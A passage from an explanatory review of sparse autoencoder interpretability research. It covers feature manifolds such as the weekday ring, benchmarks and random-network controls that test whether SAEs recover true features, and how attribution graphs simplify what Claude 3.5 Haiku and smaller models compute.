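The comparison gives the curved path some advantage, because that path passes through the average activation for every answer in between. The curve from Tuesday to Friday, for example, passes through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday, where we would expect the model to give those answers. It's less clear what the parts of the curve between those averages represent.

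### Seven states or a continuous ring

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested those stretches for weekdays. It steered Llama 3.1 8B around the ring at layer 2 instead of layer 28, so most of the network's computation happened after the intervention. The output now changed in steps, barely moving near each day and changing quickly between days.

They also measured how strongly a small change at layer 2 affects layer 28. Earlier research suggests that this sensitivity is low around activations that occur naturally. Here, it dipped at each of the seven days around the ring, and the dips extended inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel.

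If the ring is continuous, some inputs should fall between the days. Gupta and colleagues tried three candidates:

- **Time of day.** Sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday" moved the activation towards the next day, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "notably dusty" caused similar shifts. Steering halfway to a neighbouring day changed the hour that the model predicted by about a minute. Steering equally far in a direction outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours.
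- **Uncertainty.** Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved activations towards the centre along one day's spoke, not around the ring towards the other day. When both days were equally likely, activations were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when one day was certain.
- **Ordinary text.** Activations for the same weekday varied widely across excerpts from the web. Most of the variation came from context that shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shift, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven separate clusters.

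These results suggest that a latent for "Monday" can represent a whole state of the model rather than an arbitrary piece of a continuous concept. Seven such latents, one for each day, would leave out only the order of the days.

The sensitivity results are less conclusive than the others. Part of the pattern came from the scores the model gives to weekday names as possible next words, although a weaker pattern remained without those scores. Weekdays are also a discrete concept, so a continuous one such as colour may behave differently.

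### Covering a circle with latents

Suppose that a concept does fill a whole circle of radius 1. An SAE can divide the circle into n equal arcs, with one latent pointing to the middle of each arc. At an angle t from the middle, the best reconstruction with that latent has a squared error of sin² t. The average over the arc is

½ − (n/4π) × sin(2π/n)

Alternatively, four latents can point right, left, up and down. At most two are active for any given point, one for its horizontal position and one for its vertical, and together they reproduce the point exactly.

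| Latents | Active at a time | Mean squared error | Average total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 arcs | 1 | 18% | 0.90 |
| 8 arcs | 1 | 5% | 0.97 |
| 24 arcs | 1 | 0.6% | 1.00 |
| 4 along the axes | 2 | 0 | 1.27 |

An L1 penalty can favour the arcs. With a weight of 0.1, the total loss is about 0.105 for 24 arcs and 0.127 for the four axis latents. The arcs also need fewer bits, because naming and transmitting one active latent takes half as many bits as two from the same dictionary.

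The sparser code requires six times as many latents, and none of their labels mentions a circle. But the axis latents are no easier to interpret. If Monday is on the right of the circle, the latent pointing right fires at 1.00 on Monday and 0.62 on Sunday and Tuesday, while the latent pointing left fires on the other four days. Neither dictionary has a latent for the concept "day of the week".

### Capture, shattering and dilution

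Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- **Compact capture:** a small, fixed group of latents represents every point.
- **Shattering:** each latent fires on its own stretch, and few fire together.
- **Dilution:** several latents fire at each point and overlap with those at neighbouring points, but no small group covers the whole manifold.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, which means covering a manifold with latents that each respond to part of it.

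The researchers prove that an SAE captures a manifold lying in a k-dimensional space if three conditions hold. Some k decoder directions must span exactly that space, the SAE must reconstruct the manifold accurately, and the absolute value of the cosine between any two dictionary directions must be below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, k is 2, so the limit is 1/3.

Real dictionaries are unlikely to meet the last condition, since even the latents for "the" and "its" in Pythia-160M have a cosine of 0.74. The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised algorithm that allows negative activations. Without them, an SAE needs at least three directions to surround the centre of a circle, and the largest cosine among three directions in a plane can't be below 0.5. The theorem shows that capture is possible in principle, but gives little reason to expect it from a trained SAE.

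Bhalla and colleagues then tested SAEs on artificial data with 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Each activation was a 128-dimensional sum of points on four of these manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at a time. When very few latents were active, manifolds broke up across unrelated groups of latents, and when many were active, manifolds became diluted. The SAEs captured manifolds best with about four active latents. The groups of latents belonging to each manifold were easiest to separate with about 8 to 16 active, which is roughly the number of dimensions that the four manifolds in an activation occupy together.

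### Finding the groups in a language model

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B, with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents. For each manifold, they picked the latents that best reconstructed it, one at a time. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions, which shows that the SAEs spread manifolds across many latents instead of capturing them compactly.

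Many of the individual latents still make sense. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from the company that employs many of these researchers, gives the labels of two latents on the temperature curve, "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". On the manifold for years, some latents fire on years with a particular last digit, while others respond to the decade. Such a scheme can need few latents, since ten for digits and twenty for decades are enough to distinguish 200 years.

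To recover the whole manifold, a reader has to find out which latents belong together. Researchers found the weekday circle in 2024 by looking for latents with similar decoder directions, but this method can fail. The decoder directions for "right" and "up" on a circle are at right angles, and those for distant parts of a long curve may also have little similarity.

Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents fire together. They record each latent as on (+1) or off (−1) and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

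p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here hᵢ reflects how often latent i fires, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between latents i and j after accounting for all the others. The link is positive when two latents tend to fire together, as in compact capture, and negative when they tend to exclude each other, as in shattering. Dilution produces a mix of the two. The method groups latents with strong links of either sign, so it can find a manifold even if its latents never fire together.

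In a comparison of five measures, the Ising links and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, separated the manifolds most clearly, while cosine similarity failed to separate them. The comparison was small, with only three latents from each of three manifolds. The full method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labelled examples. It also found a group the researchers hadn't looked for, covering measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call this approach unreliable, because latents that respond to several things obscure the groups.

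### When a common manifold uses up the dictionary

Tiling can also leave fewer latents for other concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats a dictionary as a fixed set of N latents that training distributes among features. A feature that is on or off needs one latent, and a second adds nothing. If all features were like this, the dictionary would represent the N most common ones.

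A manifold can keep using latents, because each extra one makes the tiles narrower. Suppose that the feature with rank i occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that its loss with n latents is n^−β. A small β means that each additional latent brings only a small improvement but that the improvements continue for a long time. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

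N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, doubling the dictionary's size yields only about 62 per cent more features. A single common manifold can cause this shortfall. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and β was far below α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in practice, because nobody knows α or β for real networks. When they trained SAEs on artificial spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05 and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the distance from the centre also varied, as it would if a feature could be weak or strong, the SAEs did not tile the manifold. They used only about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along an axis, so the manifold no longer took latents from rare features.

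Their estimate of α from Gemma Scope SAEs is questionable. The latents' firing frequencies fell with rank at exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer that α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. But in their model the exponent is −(1 + α), which would make α negative, so these measurements don't support the harmful case. They also offer a speculative estimate of 0.07 to 0.34, based on how language models improve with size.

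The directions in Gemma Scope dictionaries provide some evidence against very fine tiling. If 24 latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.97. Few Gemma Scope latents had a neighbour that close, and in the SAE the researchers examined, those close neighbours never fired. But this check would miss coarser tiling, since with eight latents the cosine between neighbours is only 0.71. SAEs for the image classifier Inception v1 had more near-identical neighbours, which could be tiles or duplicates.

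### What each design assumes about geometry

The result on varying strength may depend on the SAE's design. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that each kind of encoder restricts the shape of the region where a latent can fire, and therefore the concepts it can isolate:

| Design | Where a latent fires | Concepts that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from everything else |
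| TopK | In a range of angles | Those that differ in angle and all need the same number of latents |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Those that are far apart |

A flat boundary can cut an arc out of a circle only if all points have the same strength. Suppose a ReLU latent fires when an activation extends more than 0.92 in its direction. At strength 1, it covers about 23 degrees on either side. At strength 2, it covers about 63 degrees, and at strength 0.5 it never fires. This may be why tiling stopped in the experiments by Michaud and colleagues, which used only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. A TopK SAE keeps only the latents with the largest values, so doubling an activation needn't change which latents fire. TopK SAEs might therefore keep tiling a manifold when its strength varies.

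Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits on artificial data in which each cluster of points represented a concept. Some ReLU or JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 for clusters that a flat boundary could separate from the rest, but none scored above 0.5 for clusters that it couldn't. In another test, on concepts with between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80 per cent of a concept's variance only when it used more active latents than the concept had dimensions.

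Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, which measures an activation's distance from a set of learned points and reconstructs the activation as a weighted average. It reached an F1 score of 1 for both kinds of cluster. However, they studied concepts that exclude one another, whereas a language model usually represents many at once. Bhalla and colleagues prove that learned points of this kind can't separate manifolds that occur together, because each point stands for a particular combination. Covering every combination of seven weekdays and ten ages would take 70 points, whereas 17 separate directions could cover them. On Llama 3.1 8B, SpaDE explained only about 62 per cent of the variance, compared with at least 84 per cent for the standard designs.

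### How much the geometry explains

Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds account for many known problems with SAEs, including splitting, disagreement between training runs and weak steering.

Tiling produces splitting, since a larger dictionary can divide a temperature curve into shorter stretches. But Chanin and colleagues showed with artificial data that absorption also occurs without curves. In the SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained on embeddings from gemini-embedding-2, allowing more active latents was enough to restore lost general latents. Manifolds can therefore be only one of several causes of these effects.

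Manifolds can also lead training runs to learn different latents, as can any space with several equally good sets of axes. A single circle doesn't explain much of the difference, though. If two runs each spread four latents evenly around the same circle, every latent in one run is within 45 degrees of a latent in the other. The cosine between them is at least 0.707, so they still count as a match at the usual threshold. Latents with no close counterpart need another explanation, such as uneven spacing or a manifold with more dimensions.

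Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs and found that their decoder directions agreed poorly, but their activations on a given manifold agreed well. This fits the earlier finding that regions are more reproducible than the latents within them. Some of this agreement is expected, since all the SAEs reconstruct the same network activations and must preserve most of the manifold's shape.

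The evidence on steering is indirect, because Wurgaft and colleagues compared a curve with straight lines between average activations, not with the decoder directions of single SAE latents. Their results show that a straight path can leave the manifold, but they don't show how often this causes steering with a latent to fail. For time of day, steering worked along a straight direction but not along the ring.

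### The case for keeping directions

Even a curved manifold lies in a flat space spanned by a few directions, so those directions can describe it exactly. The Ising method also needs an SAE's latents to find manifolds. Goodfire, which is developing new methods for finding manifolds, accepts that methods based on directions are still useful.

Some computations on manifolds also produce linear structure. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the distance to the end of the line and arranges its estimates so that a flat boundary separates cases where it should break the line from cases where it shouldn't. In the weekday experiments, growing uncertainty weakened the activation along a day's spoke, and a latent's activation value can represent such a change.

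But directions alone may not give a reader the concept. The theory of atomic features assumes that feature strengths vary freely, whereas on a circle the horizontal position determines the vertical one except for its sign. A list of separate latents leaves out this constraint. A single entry for "temperature" with a position along its curve would be shorter to read than a label for every stretch of the curve, and it would keep the order of the values.

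Whether a manifold is a better unit than separate latents depends on what the activations between its named points represent. If the activations between "red" and "orange" represent real intermediate shades, separate latents for the two colours break up a continuous concept. If they represent nothing, as seems to be the case between Monday and Tuesday, separate latents match how the model represents the concept. Gupta and colleagues leave testing this for colour to future work.

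## Do the methods recover known features and beat random controls?

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents against one. Accurate reconstructions, sensible labels and agreement between runs are indirect evidence. Two kinds of experiment test SAEs more directly. In one, researchers generate artificial activations from features they have chosen and check whether an SAE finds those features. In the other, they randomise the network or parts of the SAE, leaving little or nothing meaningful to learn, and check whether the usual scores fall.

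### 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations that fit the linear representation hypothesis exactly. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, one for each feature. For each activation, they switched features on or off independently, with about 20 active at a time, and added up the active features' directions, each scaled by a random strength. Their SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, which matched the data.

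When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity to them above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the features.

In a more realistic version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones.

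A method can achieve much of the reconstruction by finding only the common features. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all feature activations and a similar share of the variance.

The version with equal frequencies shows that an SAE can also reconstruct activations from the wrong directions. There are about 5 × 10⁵¹ ways to choose 20 latents out of 3,200. In a space of only 100 dimensions, many of these sets can closely approximate a given activation even if none of their latents matches a true feature.

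TopK found nearly all of the features when they were equally common, so the data contained enough information to find them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit of exactly 20 latents per activation leaves less room for alternative solutions.

### Too few active latents

Korznikov and colleagues could set L0 correctly because they knew how many features were active. Nobody knows this number for a language model. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested what happens when L0 is wrong. They used five features at right angles, each present in 40 per cent of inputs, so two were active on average. An SAE with the correct L0 of 2 recovered all five.

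They then started another SAE at the correct solution but limited it to an average of 1.8 active latents, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for four of the features took on a positive component of the fifth feature's direction when it tended to occur with those four, and a negative component when it tended to occur without them.

A small example shows why mixing reduces the SAE's error. Suppose that feature a is present in half of all inputs, and feature b in 80 per cent of the inputs with a and 20 per cent of the others. Both have a strength of 1, and the SAE has no latent for b. Without mixing, the best it can do is add 0.5b to every reconstruction through its constant offset, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. If it instead adds 0.2b to every reconstruction and gives a's latent the direction a + 0.6b, the error falls to 0.16. If the two percentages are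 swapped, the best direction is a − 0.6b.

Absorption requires that one concept never, or almost never, occurs without another, but this kind of mixing requires only a correlation, so it could affect almost every latent. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example, a latent for French poetry has a negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two subjects rarely appear together.

In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. A researcher who chose between the two by reconstruction error would reject the correct one. Setting L0 too high did less damage than setting it too low, since many latents were still correct at 18 but every latent was affected at 5. Raising L0 from 2 to 11 during training didn't fully repair the latents, but lowering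 it from 20 to 11 still gave the correct features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for the right L0 in a real network by calculating the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B, it indicated an L0 at which small groups of latents also classified text best. The researchers conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0, which fits Peng and colleagues' explanation of splitting in embedding models. However, like the C²R penalty, the method assumes that true features are nearly at right angles to each other, so it may indicate the wrong L0 if they aren't.

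### A benchmark with 16,384 features

Five or 50 independent directions are a poor model of language. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark that has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. Two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a child feature can be active only if its parent is, and features are also correlated. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because the same is probably true of SAEs for language models.

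None of the five tested designs recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 score of about 0.88 for detecting when a feature was active, compared with 0.974 for probes trained on the correct answers. A higher L0 increased recall but lowered precision, as it did for first letters in Gemma.

Matching-pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance and matched the features less well. The researchers infer that choosing latents one at a time lets an SAE exploit accidental overlaps between directions.

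Every feature in this benchmark is a direction, so curved concepts can't have caused the errors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore attribute the errors to the SAEs and their training. Some errors are hard to avoid when there are four features for every latent, because mixing features lowers the loss. But they argue that a good method should still find clean features.

Training details also affect recovery. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark. With 20 active latents, TopK had the highest average cosine similarity to the true features (0.64) and Matryoshka the lowest (0.31). Matryoshka did best in the original experiments, but those didn't include TopK. The two teams used different settings and measures of recovery, so neither ranking is reliable.

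It's uncertain how closely either dataset resembles a real network. In the benchmark, a feature's cosine with its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is similar to packing a billion features into a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. The same average is about 0.35 for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, so the data that Korznikov and colleagues generated are probably more crowded than real activations. But the features in those data are independent, which should make them easier to separate. The recovery rate of 7 to 9 per cent therefore shows that a method can explain 71 per cent of the variance and still miss most features, but it isn't an estimate for language models.

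### Latents from random networks

Random controls avoid the need to invent realistic data. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. For some versions, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and for another they used the models as they were before training. They also fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token's usual input, so the same token had a different input each time it appeared.

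The SAEs for random networks often scored similarly to those for trained networks on reconstruction and automated interpretation. With the random inputs, automated interpretation scores were close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap in one-layer models.

Text is already sparse, since most words are absent from most positions, so even a random network can produce nameable latents. If the input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is a sum of the same few features in new directions. Heap and colleagues also found that a small random network with a nonlinearity could make data easier to describe sparsely. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

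A latent for the word "dog" in a random network can therefore have an accurate label, because its activation depends on the word, even though the network hasn't learned anything about dogs. Automated interpretation checks the label against the text, so it can't distinguish this latent from one that reflects something the network learned.

Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random networks differed in the range of tokens that activated each latent. They measured this range by calculating the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens in its strongest examples. The entropy is 0 if a latent activates on a single token. In trained networks, it rose in later layers, as we would expect if latents became more abstract. In random networks, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way, because many latents activated on only one or a few tokens. High entropy alone isn't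 proof of abstraction, because it was also high with the random inputs.

Their result therefore means that a good average label score can't show that SAEs find something a trained network has learned. The result doesn't rule out that they do, as Heap and colleagues say.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the network trained and randomised parts of the SAE. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they compared ordinary SAEs with three controls, all with 73,728 latents:

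- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at random values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Probing measures how accurately one or five latents classify text, and random guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing swaps latent values between two subjects, for example to change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while keeping French as its answer for the language Parisians speak.

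| Test | Trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretation, and the trained one scored 0.90. Only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7 with a frozen encoder.

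Korznikov and colleagues write that their controls match trained SAEs, but no single control matches them on every test. The soft-frozen decoder matches them on labels and editing, and the frozen decoder comes closest on probing. Across three layers in two language models, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the controls in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better on probing with one latent in 21 of 30 comparisons and on editing in 20 of 30.

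The soft-frozen decoder could also learn a good deal, so it is not a fully random control. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point, and Leask and colleagues counted Gemma latents as matching at 0.4. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a minimum of 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.31. Editing then scored 0.68 and probing with one latent scored 0.64, so even a nearly random decoder kept most of the editing score.

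### Controls and weak scores

A control can match a trained SAE because training achieved little, or because the test doesn't measure what training changed. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, provides evidence for the second explanation. He took a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B and either shuffled its decoder directions among the latents or made all its weights random, while keeping about the same L0:

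| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Causal editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Shuffling the decoder doesn't affect the first two scores, because they depend only on when latents fire. High scores on these tests are therefore unsurprising for an SAE with a frozen decoder, whose encoder was still trained. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for labels and probing, and it scored worse than the trained SAE on both. The fully random SAE was also clearly worse on all three tests, although its probing score of 0.74 could easily be mistaken for that of a mediocre SAE.

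Some tests do not reliably measure how well an SAE's latents match the true features, even when those features are known. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin found that probing with 16 latents was over 99 per cent accurate for almost every trained SAE, although the average cosine similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Another test measures how well switching off latents removes a misleading correlation from a classifier. A dictionary containing exactly the true features scored lower on this test than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

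The random controls do well partly because the tests are weak. But the positive evidence for trained SAEs comes largely from the same tests, so their weakness makes that evidence less convincing too. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

They also propose that training may only slightly adjust random directions. In one SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5 per cent of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most decoder directions were still close to their starting points.

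Agreement between training runs counts against this as a general account of finished SAEs. If two runs start from unrelated directions and each latent keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point, even two latents that move towards the same feature will have a cosine of only about 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) with each other. The usual threshold for a match is 0.7, and about half of the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs had a match above it in almost all the other runs. Those latents must have moved much further than the soft-frozen control allows.

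## Do features simplify the account of what a network computes?

If 50 latents describe an activation at one layer and another 50 describe it at the next, a reader has 100 labels to understand. Explaining how the first layer produces the second may also require up to 2,500 links between the two sets of latents. The explanation of how the network reaches its answer can therefore be long even when the description of each layer is short.

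The best-known attempt to explain computation with latents is Anthropic's attribution graph, which Lindsey and colleagues used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it on that model and on a smaller 18-layer research model.

### Building an attribution graph

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feedforward blocks, which process each token separately. An attribution graph traces one prompt through the model in five steps:

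1. **Replace the feedforward blocks.** The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the blocks' outputs and put it in their place. The result is called the replacement model.
2. **Correct it for one prompt.** They add back whatever the transcoder missed, as fixed "error nodes", and hold the attention patterns at their original values. The replacement now gives exactly the original output.
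3. **Link the active latents.** The link from one latent to a later one is the first latent's activation multiplied by the weight between them. With an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1 to the later latent's input.
4. **Prune.** They add up each node's influence on the output along all paths, and drop the nodes and links that matter least.
5. **Group.** They sort latents with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand and draw a diagram of the links between these groups.

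Error nodes influence other nodes but have no incoming links, because nothing in the graph explains them. Without the correction in the second step, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original model in only about half of the test cases. The test cases were tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

### From hundreds of latents to a few boxes

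The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Around a hundred latents are active on each token, so even this short prompt activates several hundred. Ameisen and colleagues give the effect of pruning for a similar prompt, about an "International Advanced Security Group". Completeness measures how far the graph accounts for the inputs to its important nodes, with errors and pruned nodes counting as unexplained:

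| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Grouping latents makes the graph smaller still. In the "DAG" example, three latents respond to the word "digital" in different letter cases and contexts. The researchers treat them as one supernode because all three promote the same later nodes and, for this prompt, it only matters that the word starts with D. Another supernode, "say D_", has six latents that promote an acronym starting with D, while "say _A" has only one. The finished diagram leads from the three words to their initials, then to "say DA_" and "say DAG".

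In the 15 human-annotated graphs of Gemma 2 2B reported in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), annotators put an average of 33.7 latents into 6.6 groups, or about five to a group. But at the paper's pruning level, such graphs have about 585 latents. Selecting 34 of them shortens the account by a factor of 17, so most of the brevity comes from leaving latents out rather than from grouping them.

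Many of the omitted latents may have little influence, but some are necessary. Ameisen and colleagues say that their diagrams often exclude "boring" parts, such as latents that recognise a maths problem, and that they deliberately don't measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams explain.

### Does the concept or the analyst unify a group?

A supernode could be one real concept that the transcoder has spread over several latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but found none. The latents also seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew. Since the model produces the same word in all twelve contexts, the lack of a general latent looks like another case of feature splitting.

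In arithmetic, some of the fragments are unavoidable. A latent or neuron fires when the sum of its inputs passes a threshold. If one fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two problems together contain the same numbers in the same positions. The network therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" in a single step from the separate numbers, and needs intermediate units for particular combinations. The transcoder has latents for such combinations, including "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". In the 18-layer model, 2,931 latents are prominent on two-digit addition, which has only 10,000 possible problems. The network's method is itself longer than a schoolchild's, which needs a table for single digits and a rule for carrying, because the network combines many rough estimates of the sum with separate calculations of the last digit.

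Other groups depend more on the analyst's judgment. For a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, Ameisen and colleagues built a supernode that includes latents for other celebrities and one that fires more strongly on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". They accept such latents if one aspect of them matters for the prompt. Similarly, the three "digital" latents belong together under "starts with D" when the prompt involves an acronym, but they might be grouped differently for a prompt about electronics.

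If a group were only one person's impression, another annotator would have trouble reproducing it. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini read the latents' labels and sort them into groups. They then wrote one label for each group and used it in two tests. A language model had to find the group's latent among ten descriptions, and to pick the five texts out of ten that activate the group:

| Groups made by | Correct latent | Correct texts |
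|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, from the 50 most influential latents | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Chance assignment | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The groups made by people and by GPT-5 mini are far more coherent than random ones. GPT-5 mini's lead on the first test means little, because it grouped the latents by the same kind of description that the test uses. Both tests also measure whether the labels fit together. A good fit doesn't show that the network treats the latents as a unit.

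*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) groups units by what they do instead of by their labels. For each unit, it calculates which input tokens activate the unit and which outputs the unit promotes. It then scores the similarity of two units as the harmonic mean of their input similarity and their output similarity, so the score is high only if both are high. An input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 give a score of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5.

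They applied this to neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on questions about state capitals. The silhouette score, which compares how close each unit is to its own group and to the nearest other group, was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. A score of 1 means clear separation and 0 means overlapping groups. None of the nine grouping methods they compared scored above 0.27. They also had to choose the number of groups themselves. Latents might separate better, since neurons that respond to several things could blur the groups, but these results give no sign of natural boundaries between supernodes.

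### Testing the Dallas example

Interventions can show whether a group matters to the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together promote "say Austin", alongside a more direct path. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "Dallas" group, "Texas" became weaker but "say a capital" hardly changed. When they replaced the "Texas" latents with "California" latents from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the groups and labels before measuring these effects.

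Patel and colleagues tested 100 questions of this kind on Gemma 2 2B, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. Their automatic method found a group for the state or country in 97 cases. Suppressing this group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying it raised that probability. But in arithmetic, the method's labels were too coarse to capture the known steps.

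Suppressing any set of influential latents might have a similar effect on the output, so a change in the output doesn't prove that the grouping is right. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) therefore compares its groups with random latents from the same layers and with the most influential latents regardless of their labels. The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is stronger evidence for the grouping, because a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce the capital of the right state.

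Joshi and colleagues distinguish between changing a network's behaviour on the tested prompts and finding the mechanism behind that behaviour. Changing the behaviour isn't enough to identify the mechanism, because intervening on other parts of the network could have the same effect. The result also may not hold for new prompts.

### When the graph is simpler than the network

The replacement model can also make a computation look shorter than it is. In a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy, transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" latents. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into latents in the first layer. On a prompt of this kind, merging shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 links to 2.3. But the separate transcoders also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforcing each other across layers, which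 the shorter graph leaves out. If the original network has this reinforcement too, the shorter graph is easier to read because it describes a different computation.

Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same change to the replacement and the original, then comparing the effects. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew much larger in later layers. Within the graphs, one latent's calculated influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first latent. The graphs are thus reasonably good for identifying which latents matter, but poor for estimating the exact size of effects many layers away.

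Some computations are missing from the graph. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. That step depends on the model's attention patterns, which the method takes as given. The researchers also couldn't trace why the model refused a scrambled-spelling request for malware, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

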